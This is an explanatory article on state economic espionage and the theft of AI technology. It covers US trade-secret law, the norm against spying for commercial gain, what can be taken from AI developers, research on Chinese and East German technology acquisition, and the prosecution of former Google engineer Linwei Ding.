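# Economic espionage by states and the theft of AI technology

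## What economic espionage is and what can be stolen from AI developers

Economic espionage is the theft of commercial secrets at a state's direction or for a state's benefit. The secret may be a chemical process, a sealed bid, a chip design or a computer program, and the thief may be an intelligence officer, a hacker or an engineer about to change jobs. The concept comes from intelligence studies and international relations, and it drew wide attention at the end of the Cold War. In *Economic Espionage* (1992), testimony to Congress from its audit office, Socolar quoted the CIA director's warning that some foreign intelligence services had turned from politics to economics. Since about 2020, writers on security have applied the idea to AI. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) describes a December 2026 New York Times report, based on court records and more than 20 interviews,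 that China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors all threaten American AI companies.

Economic espionage differs from ordinary espionage, which targets government secrets such as war plans and diplomatic cables, and from industrial espionage, in which a firm steals from a rival for its own profit without state involvement. From outside, a theft for a firm and a theft for a state can look the same. In 1982 employees of the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport stolen IBM property, including design documents for unreleased computers. Socolar cited the case to show how hard it is to tell whether a government was involved in a theft when it works closely with its industry. In *Economic Espionage*, later testimony from the same office, Cooper (1996) described an unnamed American ally with no official foreign intelligence service. Its private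 companies collected intelligence abroad, and its government obtained much of what they gathered.

Technology transfer is a much wider category that covers any movement of technical knowledge from one country to another. Most of it is lawful, as when a company licenses a patent, an investor buys a start-up along with its engineers, a student returns home after a doctorate abroad, or a laboratory publishes a paper. A government can plan and pay for all of this without stealing anything, because the owner has consented or no secret remains to take. Consent is less clear when a government applies pressure. Some governments have made foreign firms hand over technology as a condition of entering the market, a practice that the United States and China both pledged in 2015 not to pursue as general policy, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Economic Relations* (2015). Such a transfer may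 be unfair, but it is made under a contract and is not theft.

In most legal disputes, the difference between theft and lawful transfer depends on whether the information is a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The U.S. Code's definition (*18 USC 1839*) includes financial, scientific, technical and engineering information of every form, "whether tangible or intangible", so it can cover an idea as well as a document. A model is no longer secret once its developer has released it for anyone to download, however much it cost to train.

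### The two offences in American law

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes, both set out in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*. One of them, theft of trade secrets (Section 1832), covers secrets related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Prosecutors must show that the thief intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The maximum prison term is 10 years.

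Section 1831, which bears the name economic espionage, covers the same acts of taking but replaces the commercial tests with a political one. The thief must have intended or known that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a foreign instrumentality or a foreign agent. The maximum term is 15 years, and an individual may also have to pay up to $5 million. For an organisation the ceiling is $10 million or three times the value of the secret to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs the organisation avoided by stealing. (Section 1832 has the same formula with a floor of $5 million.)

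Both sections cover stealing a trade secret by copying, downloading or e-mailing it, as well as by physically removing documents. They also cover buying a secret while knowing it was stolen, and attempts and conspiracies. For attempts and conspiracies, the prosecution need not prove that the information was in fact a trade secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, it is enough that the defendant reasonably believed it was.

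The statute defines a foreign instrumentality as any agency, ministry, institution, association, firm or other body that is "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy or other representative of such a government. *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, the Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors, draws on the debates in Congress to explain "substantially". The test is whether the government in practice directs the company's activities, so a company may fall outside the definition even if the state holds a majority of its shares, or within it if the state holds only 10 per cent. "Benefit" is defined broadly and includes reputational, strategic or tactical gains. Where a foreign company steals for itself and there is no evidence of state sponsorship, the guidance directs prosecutors to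 section 1832.

The American crime is therefore narrower than the everyday concept. A theft that served a foreign state can still end in a conviction for trade-secret theft alone, because prosecutors must prove the link to the state separately, which is difficult. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under both sections over the same AI documents.

The act also exempts otherwise lawful activity by American government bodies. Policy, rather than the act, restrains US intelligence agencies from stealing commercial secrets abroad, and that policy has long been disputed.

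### Spying for security and spying for profit

The American position is that states may spy on companies and governments to protect themselves, but may not steal secrets to enrich their own firms. Rascoff's *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms* traces the rule back at least to the 1970s, when White House advisers considered helping Detroit's carmakers against Japanese competition and decided that the government should not pass them intelligence. Jimmy Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, wanted to drop the rule but gave way to opposition from his senior staff. No statute or executive order set out the rule until January 2014, when a directive from President Obama barred the collection of foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage.

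China accepted a version of it in September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) records an agreement that neither government will conduct or "knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same commitment in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Both governments also published a broader sentence, without the word "cyber", affirming that states should not misappropriate intellectual property for their companies' advantage. The cyber clause is firmer because it covers what the two governments "will" not do, rather than what states in general "should" not do.

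The clause leaves out much economic espionage. The Diplomat's *What US Experts Get Wrong About Economic Espionage* (2015) criticised commentators for describing the deal as a ban on economic intelligence collection, and pointed out that no international legal norm forbids economic cyber espionage confined to gathering information. Whether the clause covers a theft depends on the intent behind it, which leaves a large gap for AI because the same model can write software for a company and analyse intercepts for an army. A government that stole a model for its armed forces could claim it had kept its 2015 commitment, though the person who stole it would still have committed a crime under section 1831.

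HCSS's *Responding to Chinese Economic Espionage* (2021), a case study from a Dutch research institute, found that Chinese cyber espionage fell significantly after the agreement and resurged as relations soured. *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* (Baker, 2025) cites a 2018 judgement that commercial theft from China "never came close to ceasing". It adds that China has not renewed its pledge, and nor has the G20, whose members made a similar one in 2015. Both accounts can be right, since a campaign may shrink for a time without stopping.

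Critics call the American rule self-serving because the United States has a great deal of intellectual property to lose and unrivalled means of spying on other countries. *The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle* (Goldsmith, 2014), written just after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, argued that the rule has no basis in international law, which has traditionally not regulated espionage. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, cited press reports that American agencies had taken information from the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, which the rule permits. The National Security Agency may not spy on Airbus and give the results to Boeing, but it may help American industry by spying on European trade negotiators.

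Defenders of the distinction have two replies. Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence whom Rascoff quotes, argues that it follows international trade law, which already treats theft for a commercial purpose as a wrong. Rascoff doubts that self-interest explains the distinction's history, because the United States kept it when dropping it would have been advantageous, and other rich countries with much to protect did not adopt it. He points instead to the culture of the CIA, whose officers thought it beneath them to risk their lives for a company. That plausibly explains why American officials believe in the distinction, but it gives China no reason to accept it.

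American allies have not kept to the rule either, which gives the critics some support. In the best-documented case, a former director of the French foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, publicly admitted directing French intelligence to collect economic information in the United States and other countries. According to Socolar, in one operation the service compiled a secret dossier on the proposals of American and Soviet companies that were competing with a French firm to sell fighter jets to India, and French negotiators used it to win the billion-dollar contract. The evidence is unusually good because the official responsible volunteered it and because it connects a state order to a commercial gain. Socolar's other French examples, which concern IBM and the glassmaker Corning, rest on allegation. In 1986, guards at Recon/Optical, an Illinois maker of surveillance cameras, caught three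 Israeli air force officers stealing 50,000 pages of technical documents, a theft that *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* links to a competing Israeli firm.

Some Americans now want to abandon this restraint. Baker, once the National Security Agency's chief lawyer, proposes starting cautiously, with industries that China has already targeted. *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) argues that the old reasons for abstaining no longer hold now that national security depends heavily on private innovation.

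### What there is to take

AI developers hold several kinds of valuable knowledge, which differ in how easily they can be transferred and how useful they are to the recipient.

| Asset | Form | How it could leave | What the taker still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A file of numbers learned in training | An intruder or insider copies the file | Code to run the model, and enough suitable chips |
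| Algorithmic insights | Unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better, in code, documents and people's heads | A conversation, a few lines of code, a glimpse of a screen, a researcher who changes employer | Staff who can apply the idea, plus chips and data for a training run |
| Chip know-how | Designs, process recipes and practical experience | Copied files, or engineers who move | Factories, specialised machines and manufacturing experience |
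| Model outputs | The answers a model gives its users | Through the ordinary service, in reply to the taker's own questions | A model of its own to train, and the chips to train it |

Of the things that can be stolen from an AI developer, model weights are the closest to a finished product. Whoever copies them has the result of an expensive training run and can use it immediately if they have the hardware. But the weights do not show how to build the next model, and they lose value as newer models appear. Because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may not notice the theft.

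Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that insights, unlike weights, generally cannot be isolated as a single digital object, and that cyber defences alone cannot protect them. An insight may also remain useful longer than any one model, since a better training method can improve every later model. Theft of insights is also hard to distinguish from lawful transfer, because a researcher who moves to a foreign laboratory may lawfully take along skill and judgement but not the former employer's secrets, and the two are hard to separate.

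Documents contain only a small part of what a chip manufacturer knows. A state that steals a chip design still needs a plant able to make the chip, and to use a stolen process recipe it needs the machines and people who have made the recipe work. AI developers also lack much of this knowledge themselves. Baker notes that the best chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and the most advanced manufacturing takes place in Taiwan.

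Model outputs fit the definition least well. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused China-based AI companies of distilling leading US models, which means training other models on their outputs. The agencies called this theft of trade secrets, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). But developers sell their models' answers to the public, so an individual answer is hard to describe as a secret. The stronger argument is that a large enough collection of answers, obtained by deception, reveals something the developer does keep secret, such as how the model reasons. Even if a court accepted this argument, distillation by a private company for its own profit would be industrial rather than economic espionage unless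 someone showed that a state had directed it or was meant to benefit.

### Three questions and the evidence for them

Any suspected theft of AI technology raises the questions of whether a state is behind it, whether it helps the thief, and how vulnerable AI developers are. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a state may order a theft that yields nothing usable, and a company with poor security may never have had anything stolen.

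The 2020 volume *China's Quest for Foreign Technology*, edited by William Hannas and Didi Kirsten Tatlow, examines the plans and institutions of states that collect foreign technology. Such evidence bears mainly on the first question and partly on the second, since it shows what a government wants and how it tries to use foreign knowledge. Court cases and sanctions tie named people to particular secrets and sometimes to a government. They cover only the thefts that someone detected and chose to make public, and Socolar warned that many victims never learn of their loss while others keep quiet to avoid bad publicity. Evidence about exposure comes chiefly from security assessments, such as RAND's scales of attackers and defences, and from the usage data that AI companies search for signs of distillation.

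## Evidence from the records of states that collect foreign technology

Governments that collect foreign technology leave records such as ministry plans, recruitment advertisements, embassy reports on promising companies, and spy services' files on their agents. Researchers have closely studied two sets of these records: public Chinese official documents, and the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, which outsiders saw only after the state collapsed. The Chinese documents are better evidence of what a government wants, while the Stasi files are better evidence of what it gained.

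### A system larger than theft

*China's Quest for Foreign Technology: Beyond Espionage* (Hannas and Tatlow, 2021) is the fullest account of the Chinese documents. William Hannas, formerly of the CIA, is lead analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and Didi Kirsten Tatlow is a fellow of the German Council on Foreign Relations. Only one of the book's 18 chapters focuses on espionage and trade-secret cases in the United States. The rest cover recruitment, commerce, defence technology, networks in Europe, Japan and South Korea, the army, the surveillance state and other countries' attempts to respond.

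Researchers can follow an order down the Chinese state hierarchy by reading what Chinese institutions write for a Chinese audience. Hannas and Chang (2019) describe the usual sequence in *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues a directive to focus on a class of technology. Ministries write policies to carry it out, outreach offices advertise for people with the right skills, and conferences on the theme follow. Chinese associations abroad then mention the subject in minutes they post online, typically citing the original directive. These documents are good evidence that the state sets the priorities. They seldom tie it to particular acquisitions, because open sources do not normally show which office asked for a given technology on behalf of a favoured project.

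The book argues that theft is one part of a state-supported system that also includes lawful purchase, study abroad and China's own research. In their conclusion, Hannas and Tatlow call this "mixed system of borrowing, theft, and indigenous development" remarkably effective. They argue that it cuts the cost of research and lets the Communist Party avoid the intellectual openness that democracies rely on for new ideas. The opening chapter, *Chinese Technology Transfer* by Hannas and Chang, traces this attitude to the nineteenth century, when the official Zhang Zhidong proposed keeping Chinese learning as the substance and taking Western learning for its applications.

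Hannas and Chang sort the channels for acquiring foreign technology by legality. The legal channels include company takeovers, joint research, conferences and enrolment at American universities. The illegal channels are hacking, breach of contract, insider theft and traditional espionage. They call the rest "extralegal". These are organisations whose transfers outsiders do not usually scrutinise, so nobody abroad can tell whether a given transfer broke the law.

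### How the channels work

Collection begins with open technical literature. China set up a national system for acquiring foreign documents in 1956, and its staff now monitor the world's scientific publications around the clock. A civilian institute and a military counterpart do much of this work. The Chinese term for what they gather, *qingbao*, means both "information" and "intelligence". Reading published papers is lawful, and it shows planners which problems foreigners have solved and who solved them.

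*China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) counts more than 140 Chinese science diplomats at embassies and consulates in 52 countries. The Ministry of Science and Technology asks Chinese firms and institutes to fill in forms describing what they lack. One form lists "purchase of key know-how" as a type of cooperation and includes a question about whether the other country restricts exports of the technology. The diplomats look for foreigners able and willing to meet these needs, advise Chinese firms on whom to approach, and help to stage events where investors negotiate one to one with foreign businesses.

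They get help from professional associations of Chinese scientists and engineers abroad, including about two dozen large groups in the United States. Consulates court these groups and broker investments through them. Hannas and Chang found that the associations vary in their attachment to China, from loose guilds to groups that might have to register as foreign agents under American law. One group in Virginia passed two AI-related projects to the Chinese city of Tangshan in 2010 and proposed eight in 2019.

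Talent programmes pay to recruit experts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences started the first modern one in 1994, and the best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. Ministries, provinces and cities run hundreds more, and Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, applied to one. Some recruits move to China for a year or longer. Others keep a post abroad and send information back under a "two bases" arrangement. Whether this is lawful depends on what they send and what their employer has allowed.

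Research collaboration moves knowledge in both directions. Chinese state laboratories exchange visitors with foreign universities, and foreign companies run research centres in China, as Microsoft has done in Beijing since 1998. Hannas and Chang cite a Tsinghua University report in which 53 per cent of China's AI papers had international co-authors. They know of no way to measure which side gains more.

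Technology transfer centres and "returnee parks" turn the results into products. The parks, which also date from 1994, give subsidised space to start-ups whose founders have studied or worked abroad. Applicants typically need a foreign master's degree or doctorate and rights to a marketable technology of a kind the government has requested. These requests are worded so uniformly that Hannas and Chang suspect central coordination.

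### What the authors found about AI

Hannas and Chang, who also wrote the book's chapter on AI, concluded in a 2019 survey for CSET that most of the channels long used for other technologies were in use for AI. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 called for "special channels and policies" to recruit leading researchers, and encouraged Chinese companies to buy firms and open laboratories abroad. AI was eighth on a list of fields sought for the returnee parks in 2018 and second in 2019. Hannas and Chang searched for AI specialists among Thousand Talents recruits and stopped after finding 100, who were overwhelmingly from the United States and most of whom were university professors. Between 2012 and mid-2017, Chinese investors made 641 investments, worth $19 billion, in American AI and related technology.

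None of this is theft, and Hannas and Chang judged that the main practices behind AI transfers "are not illegal". They left espionage out of their study, remarking in a note that documented cases might not exist. The survey supports the claim that Beijing wanted foreign AI expertise and built on existing institutions to get it, but not the claim that the state was stealing AI secrets. The survey also predates the distillation campaigns that American agencies now allege, and its list of channels does not include model outputs.

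### The science diplomats' list

The 2021 CSET study is more quantitative than the book. The science diplomats publish a monthly bulletin of foreign "cooperation opportunities", and Fedasiuk and colleagues read every entry from 2015 to 2020. They found 642 projects belonging to 335 companies, universities, institutes and individuals in 37 countries. Of the projects, 171 (27 per cent) mentioned keywords related to AI. The most projects came from Russia (112), followed by the United States (77), Britain (62) and Japan (57). The consulate in Houston accounted for 89 per cent of the American entries, and after it closed in July 2020, entries from the United States almost stopped.

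To see whether the list had any results, the researchers picked 30 companies at random from the 2015 and 2016 entries. They concluded that 14 had partnered with a Chinese firm or otherwise exposed their intellectual property and eight had not. The other eight cases were unclear.

That result is weaker than it looks. About half of the 14 cases record a takeover, investment, licence or partnership. The evidence in the others includes a South Korean firm's attendance at a conference in Chengdu, a British firm's software developer who took an e-commerce job in Shenzhen, and an Austrian firm's appearance at a Shanghai air show more than three years before the diplomats' report. The study has no comparison group, and many similar companies that no diplomat listed must also have sought business in China in those years. A Chinese company bought the Norwegian firm Goodtech five days before the embassy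 in Oslo recommended investing in it. Fedasiuk and colleagues admit that the diplomats may sometimes have been building on existing relationships, and they call the list a "signal of intent, not capability".

The records are very good evidence of intent. They show diplomats working on behalf of nominally private firms, which matters when a court or an intelligence agency has to decide whether a company acted alone. They also show how much a state can obtain by asking. In January 2016, diplomats in Belgium recommended a supplier of semiconductor equipment, Leuven Instruments. Eleven months later, the company and a Chinese state institute set up a joint venture in Jiangsu, with its own research centre in Belgium.

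### How far the documents go

One objection to the whole approach is that plans and budgets measure effort rather than results. As evidence that China benefits, Hannas and Chang cite the number of programmes, the money spent on them and China's progress toward parity in many fields. But spending shows only that officials think foreign technology is worth having, and China's own research could explain much of the progress. Daniels (2023) reports in *CSET Analyses of China's Technology Policies and Ecosystem* that since 2016 researchers in China have produced more highly cited AI papers than researchers in the United States, although Americans still led in machine learning and language processing. By June 2026, China's advances in some sectors had raised the question of whether it needed controls to stop its own technology from leaking out, according to The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive'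 sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026). That concern is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that China has a chronic "creativity problem", which relies heavily on generalisations about Chinese culture.

The contributors also differ on how deliberate the system is. Tatlow, Walton and Puglisi, in *The Impact of China's Policies*, describe a comprehensive strategy that the Chinese state designed and carries out. Hannas and Chang wrote in 2019 that much of the network was disorganised and duplicative, and had grown mostly out of ad hoc initiatives. Their account fits the evidence better. Such a loosely organised system makes attribution harder, because an engineer who takes a secret home may be responding to a general invitation without having been told to do so.

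The other objection is that the scheme is too broad. Listing university enrolment and traditional espionage as two routes within one system encourages readers to treat students as a kind of spy. Lawful exchange also benefits the host country, which gains researchers and co-authors. The Quincy Institute, which favours diplomatic restraint, warns that broad and indiscriminate barriers would cause the United States to lose its scientific leadership.

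A count based on law, such as a tally of prosecutions, misses every transfer that was legal or that nobody examined, and Hannas and Chang think those are the majority. Imbrie and Fedasiuk (2020) add in *Untangling the Web* that Western intelligence agencies monitor many of these routes poorly precisely because they are not clearly illegal. Including these transfers is the right way to explain how China acquires technology, but it does not show how many secrets were stolen. Unexamined transfers may include thefts, so a large number of them is a reason to investigate further.

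Reviewers have mostly praised Hannas and Tatlow's book. Andrew Nathan, in *Foreign Affairs*, found it "deeply researched and sophisticated". Vann, in *China's Insatiable Thirst For Tech*, called it a superb anthology and asked whether the West should build its own system to keep its technology from being used against it. The most critical reviewer was D. Mitch in *Choice*, a review journal for academic libraries, who recommended the book but thought that each chapter read like an intelligence brief, often light on analysis. That criticism seems fair, because the book is better at cataloguing institutions than at showing what they achieved.

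### Whether taking pays

The best evidence on results comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used a Stasi database that logged the scientific and technical material its informants in the West sent home, with the date, the source's code name and a list of keywords. In a 2016 draft, they counted 189,725 items between 1968 and 1989. The 20 most productive informants provided more than a fifth of the material.

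The two economists assigned the 2,000 commonest keywords to 16 sectors of industry, which let them place all but 18.6 per cent of the items. They then compared the flow of material with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In simplified form, for each sector over three years, they estimated

change in log (West German TFP ÷ East German TFP) = β × (items received ÷ sector output) + controls

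A negative β means that spying narrowed the gap. The controls include patenting in the two countries, the initial size of the gap, and fixed differences between sectors and between years. The Stasi may have spied hardest where an industry was already falling behind or growing, which would distort β. The authors therefore repeated the estimate in two other ways, first using the flow of information from informants who were already in place at the start, and then using the sudden drops in information when an informant stopped reporting.

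They found that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Spying therefore left East Germany about 15 per cent more productive relative to West Germany, a gain that the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts at roughly 10 billion euros a year. West Germany was still 3.6 times as productive at the end, according to the working paper as reported by ITIF (2020), an American technology policy institute. Without the spying, it would have been a little over four times as productive.

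A small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and the effect was larger in sectors where East Germany was already closer to the West German level. Computers, electronics and office equipment were the main target, with about 5.3 items per million euros of output, compared with 0.2 in food and tobacco. The working paper attributed a 41 per cent productivity gain in electronics to espionage. But East German electronics had only about an eighth of West German productivity on the paper's measure, so its gain probably came more from the volume of material than from a high return on each item.

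The direction of the effect is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain. In the paper's online appendix, Glitz and Meyersson report that one more item per million euros of output was associated with a gap in output per worker about 4 per cent narrower after three years. When they leave out the computer and electronics sector, the estimate falls to 2.5 per cent and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The study covers only sixteen sectors, and many of its results miss the usual thresholds for statistical significance under a test designed for small numbers of groups. In *Overcoming barriers to technology transfer*, Hipp, Jindra and Medase (2024) criticise the economic series used in the study and argue that its patent data understate what East Germany's own inventors contributed. If they are right, some of the gain credited to spies may be due to those inventors.

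The 2016 draft also found that spying crowded out ordinary research. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a way to lead. The historian Kristie Macrakis describes a similar pattern in East German computing. Engineers there successfully reverse-engineered the IBM 360, a sought-after mainframe in the 1960s, but then ran into trouble when the country tried to make its own advanced memory chip.

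### The limits of copying

Gilli and Gilli (2019) examine failures of this kind in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. Scholars of international relations had generally assumed an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that a latecomer can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that this was truer in the past. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship to rival the British *Dreadnought*. Modern weapons, they argue, are so much more complex that copying no longer saves much time or money. Despite all its espionage, China was still struggling to match American fighter aircraft.

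The obstacle is integration, because an aircraft contains a vast number of parts and millions of lines of software that must work together under extreme conditions. In War on the Rocks, the two authors note that even 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code would cause problems that take a long time to find and fix, and any one of them might ruin a mission. Stolen blueprints do not contain the experience of solving such problems. The authors' examples in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) include jet engines, where a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and the troubled engine of China's J-15.

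Hannas and Chang cite this work and concede that the case against copying has some support, but they answer that China can do well by applying other people's inventions. The two positions are closer than they appear, and so are the German and Chinese findings. Glitz and Meyersson measured average productivity across whole industries, most of them making ordinary goods, whereas Gilli and Gilli ask whether a rival can equal the best weapon in the world. A country can raise its productivity a good deal through theft and still be unable to match that weapon.

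Most of the argument about imitation does not apply to model weights, because a copied file, unlike a copied jet engine, needs no manufacturing. Training has already solved the integration problems that make an aircraft hard to copy, apart from the work of serving the model to users. Neither study covers a stolen product of this kind. The East German experience is still a warning that a state that relies on stolen models may neglect the research it needs to train their successors.

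Algorithmic insights fit the East German findings best. A few good items from well-placed informants produced most of the gain there, and one training method could likewise be worth more than thousands of routine documents. A state should also gain more from theft if it is near the frontier and has staff who can recognise a useful idea and test it. By that reasoning, China's growing strength in AI research makes stolen insights more useful to it, though it also reduces the need to steal them. The comparison is limited because East Germany had a planned economy, faced a broad trade embargo and spied by older methods, as the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* points out. Today's American controls on advanced chips recreate part of the embargo, but ideas about AI also spread through published papers and when people change jobs, so a stolen insight may bring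 only a few months' lead.

Gilli and Gilli are the better guide to chip know-how. A chip plant has to carry out a very long series of steps with hardly any error, which is another case of the integration problem. East Germany made microelectronics its chief target but still could not reach the technological frontier through theft. Stolen files are of little use without experienced people and the right machines, so the hiring programmes and joint ventures that Hannas and Tatlow catalogue matter more for chips than for model weights, which an intruder can take without recruiting anyone.

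## Evidence from prosecutions and sanctions

Prosecutors in a criminal trial have to identify the thief, the owner and the documents. Researchers who rely on a government's published plans can seldom do that. The most detailed public trial over stolen AI technology is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Prosecutors proved that he stole from Google but have so far failed to prove that he did it for the Chinese government.

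### What Linwei Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. From May 2022 he copied internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, that he had transferred by the following spring, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of them were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

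The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists no model weights, and most of the material was closer to chip know-how.

Meanwhile, Ding was starting a second career in China. In June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young company called Rongshu, and from late October he spent five months in China, meeting investors. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to The Wire China, one of his slides claimed that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build a computing platform of that size.

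A former intern swiped the employee's badge at Google's offices while he was away. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Google locked him out of its network late that year, months after the uploads had ended, when it learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in public.

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable steps to keep the documents secret, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. They also said he had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, one of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding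 meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The case is weak evidence about whether theft helps the thief. Prosecutors argued that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", but they did not have to show that he had built anything, and the jury could convict him based on his intent.

### Intent at the moment of theft

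Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the economic espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He reasoned that although the word "espionage" appears in the title of Section 1831, the American economic espionage law, the section's text requires only that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors also did not have to show that Ding had disclosed the secrets to anyone.

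A federal appeals court in New York had read the section the same way in August 2024. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at GE Power, encrypted turbine files, hid them inside other files (steganography), and e-mailed them to himself and a partner in China. According to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Zheng* (2024), he was launching turbine businesses there and sought money and partnerships from Chinese government bodies. He argued that he had acted for himself, but the court upheld his conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage and his 24-month sentence. On this reading, the law covers someone who steals in the hope of interesting a state later, even if no official has asked for anything.

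In his 2025 ruling, Chhabria accepted the prosecutors' allegation that Ding's company was marketing its services to public universities and city governments as sufficient for a trial. He was much less persuaded by their theory that Ding knew of China's AI policies and wanted to advance them, and found it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself. The government plans that Hannas and Chang catalogue are therefore limited as evidence of intent, since an entrepreneur who quotes them to investors may only be looking for money.

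The main difficulty at trial was timing. The uploads that prosecutors treated as the theft ran from May 2022 to April 2023, but the evidence of Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 and later. In his application to a Shanghai talent plan, he promised to help China reach the "international level" in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also had evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and develop custom chips. Chhabria told them that it was a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent in the spring from what he did in the autumn.

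Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned from May 2022 to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese government, so the later evidence revealed an intent he already had. They also argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said that a few sentences at trial could have fixed the problem.

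On 20 August 2026, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. A judge may do this after a verdict if no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in the government. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

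That finding suggests that better timing alone might not have saved the charges. It is also debatable, because someone who sells a government a supercomputer normally knows that the government will benefit from the purchase, and under section 1831 knowledge is enough. The statute does not require proof that Ding "was working for China", although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* summarised the ruling as a failure to prove that.

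Ding's clumsiness seems to have helped him. The ruling called his conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026) write in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government. Zheng was convicted of conspiracy, which lasts as long as the plan does, so his prosecutors probably had less need than Ding's to match intent to the date of a particular upload.

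On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, far below the statutory maximum, and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). By October both sides had appealed. The Justice Department is seeking to reinstate the espionage convictions (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is contesting his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). If the government wins, the appeal court can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

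### Thefts for state-backed companies

Prosecutors have a simpler task when the thief has a contract with a state-owned company. Walter Liew, a California engineer, recruited employees of the chemical company DuPont to steal its process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The indictment described contracts worth roughly $28 million between Liew and the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, from 1998 to 2011. It also alleged that Chinese officials had made the process a priority in the early 1990s and had enlisted Liew to get it. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Of the American cases discussed here, Liew's most directly connects a state's plan, a payment and a theft. It also bears on whether stolen secrets are useful to the recipient, because Pangang allegedly used DuPont's to design production lines.

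The case against Pangang itself collapsed. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the government charged the company and three subsidiaries in 2012, the first such prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise. The government then spent years trying to deliver a valid summons to a defendant with no American address, a problem that contributed to a 2016 change in the federal rules.

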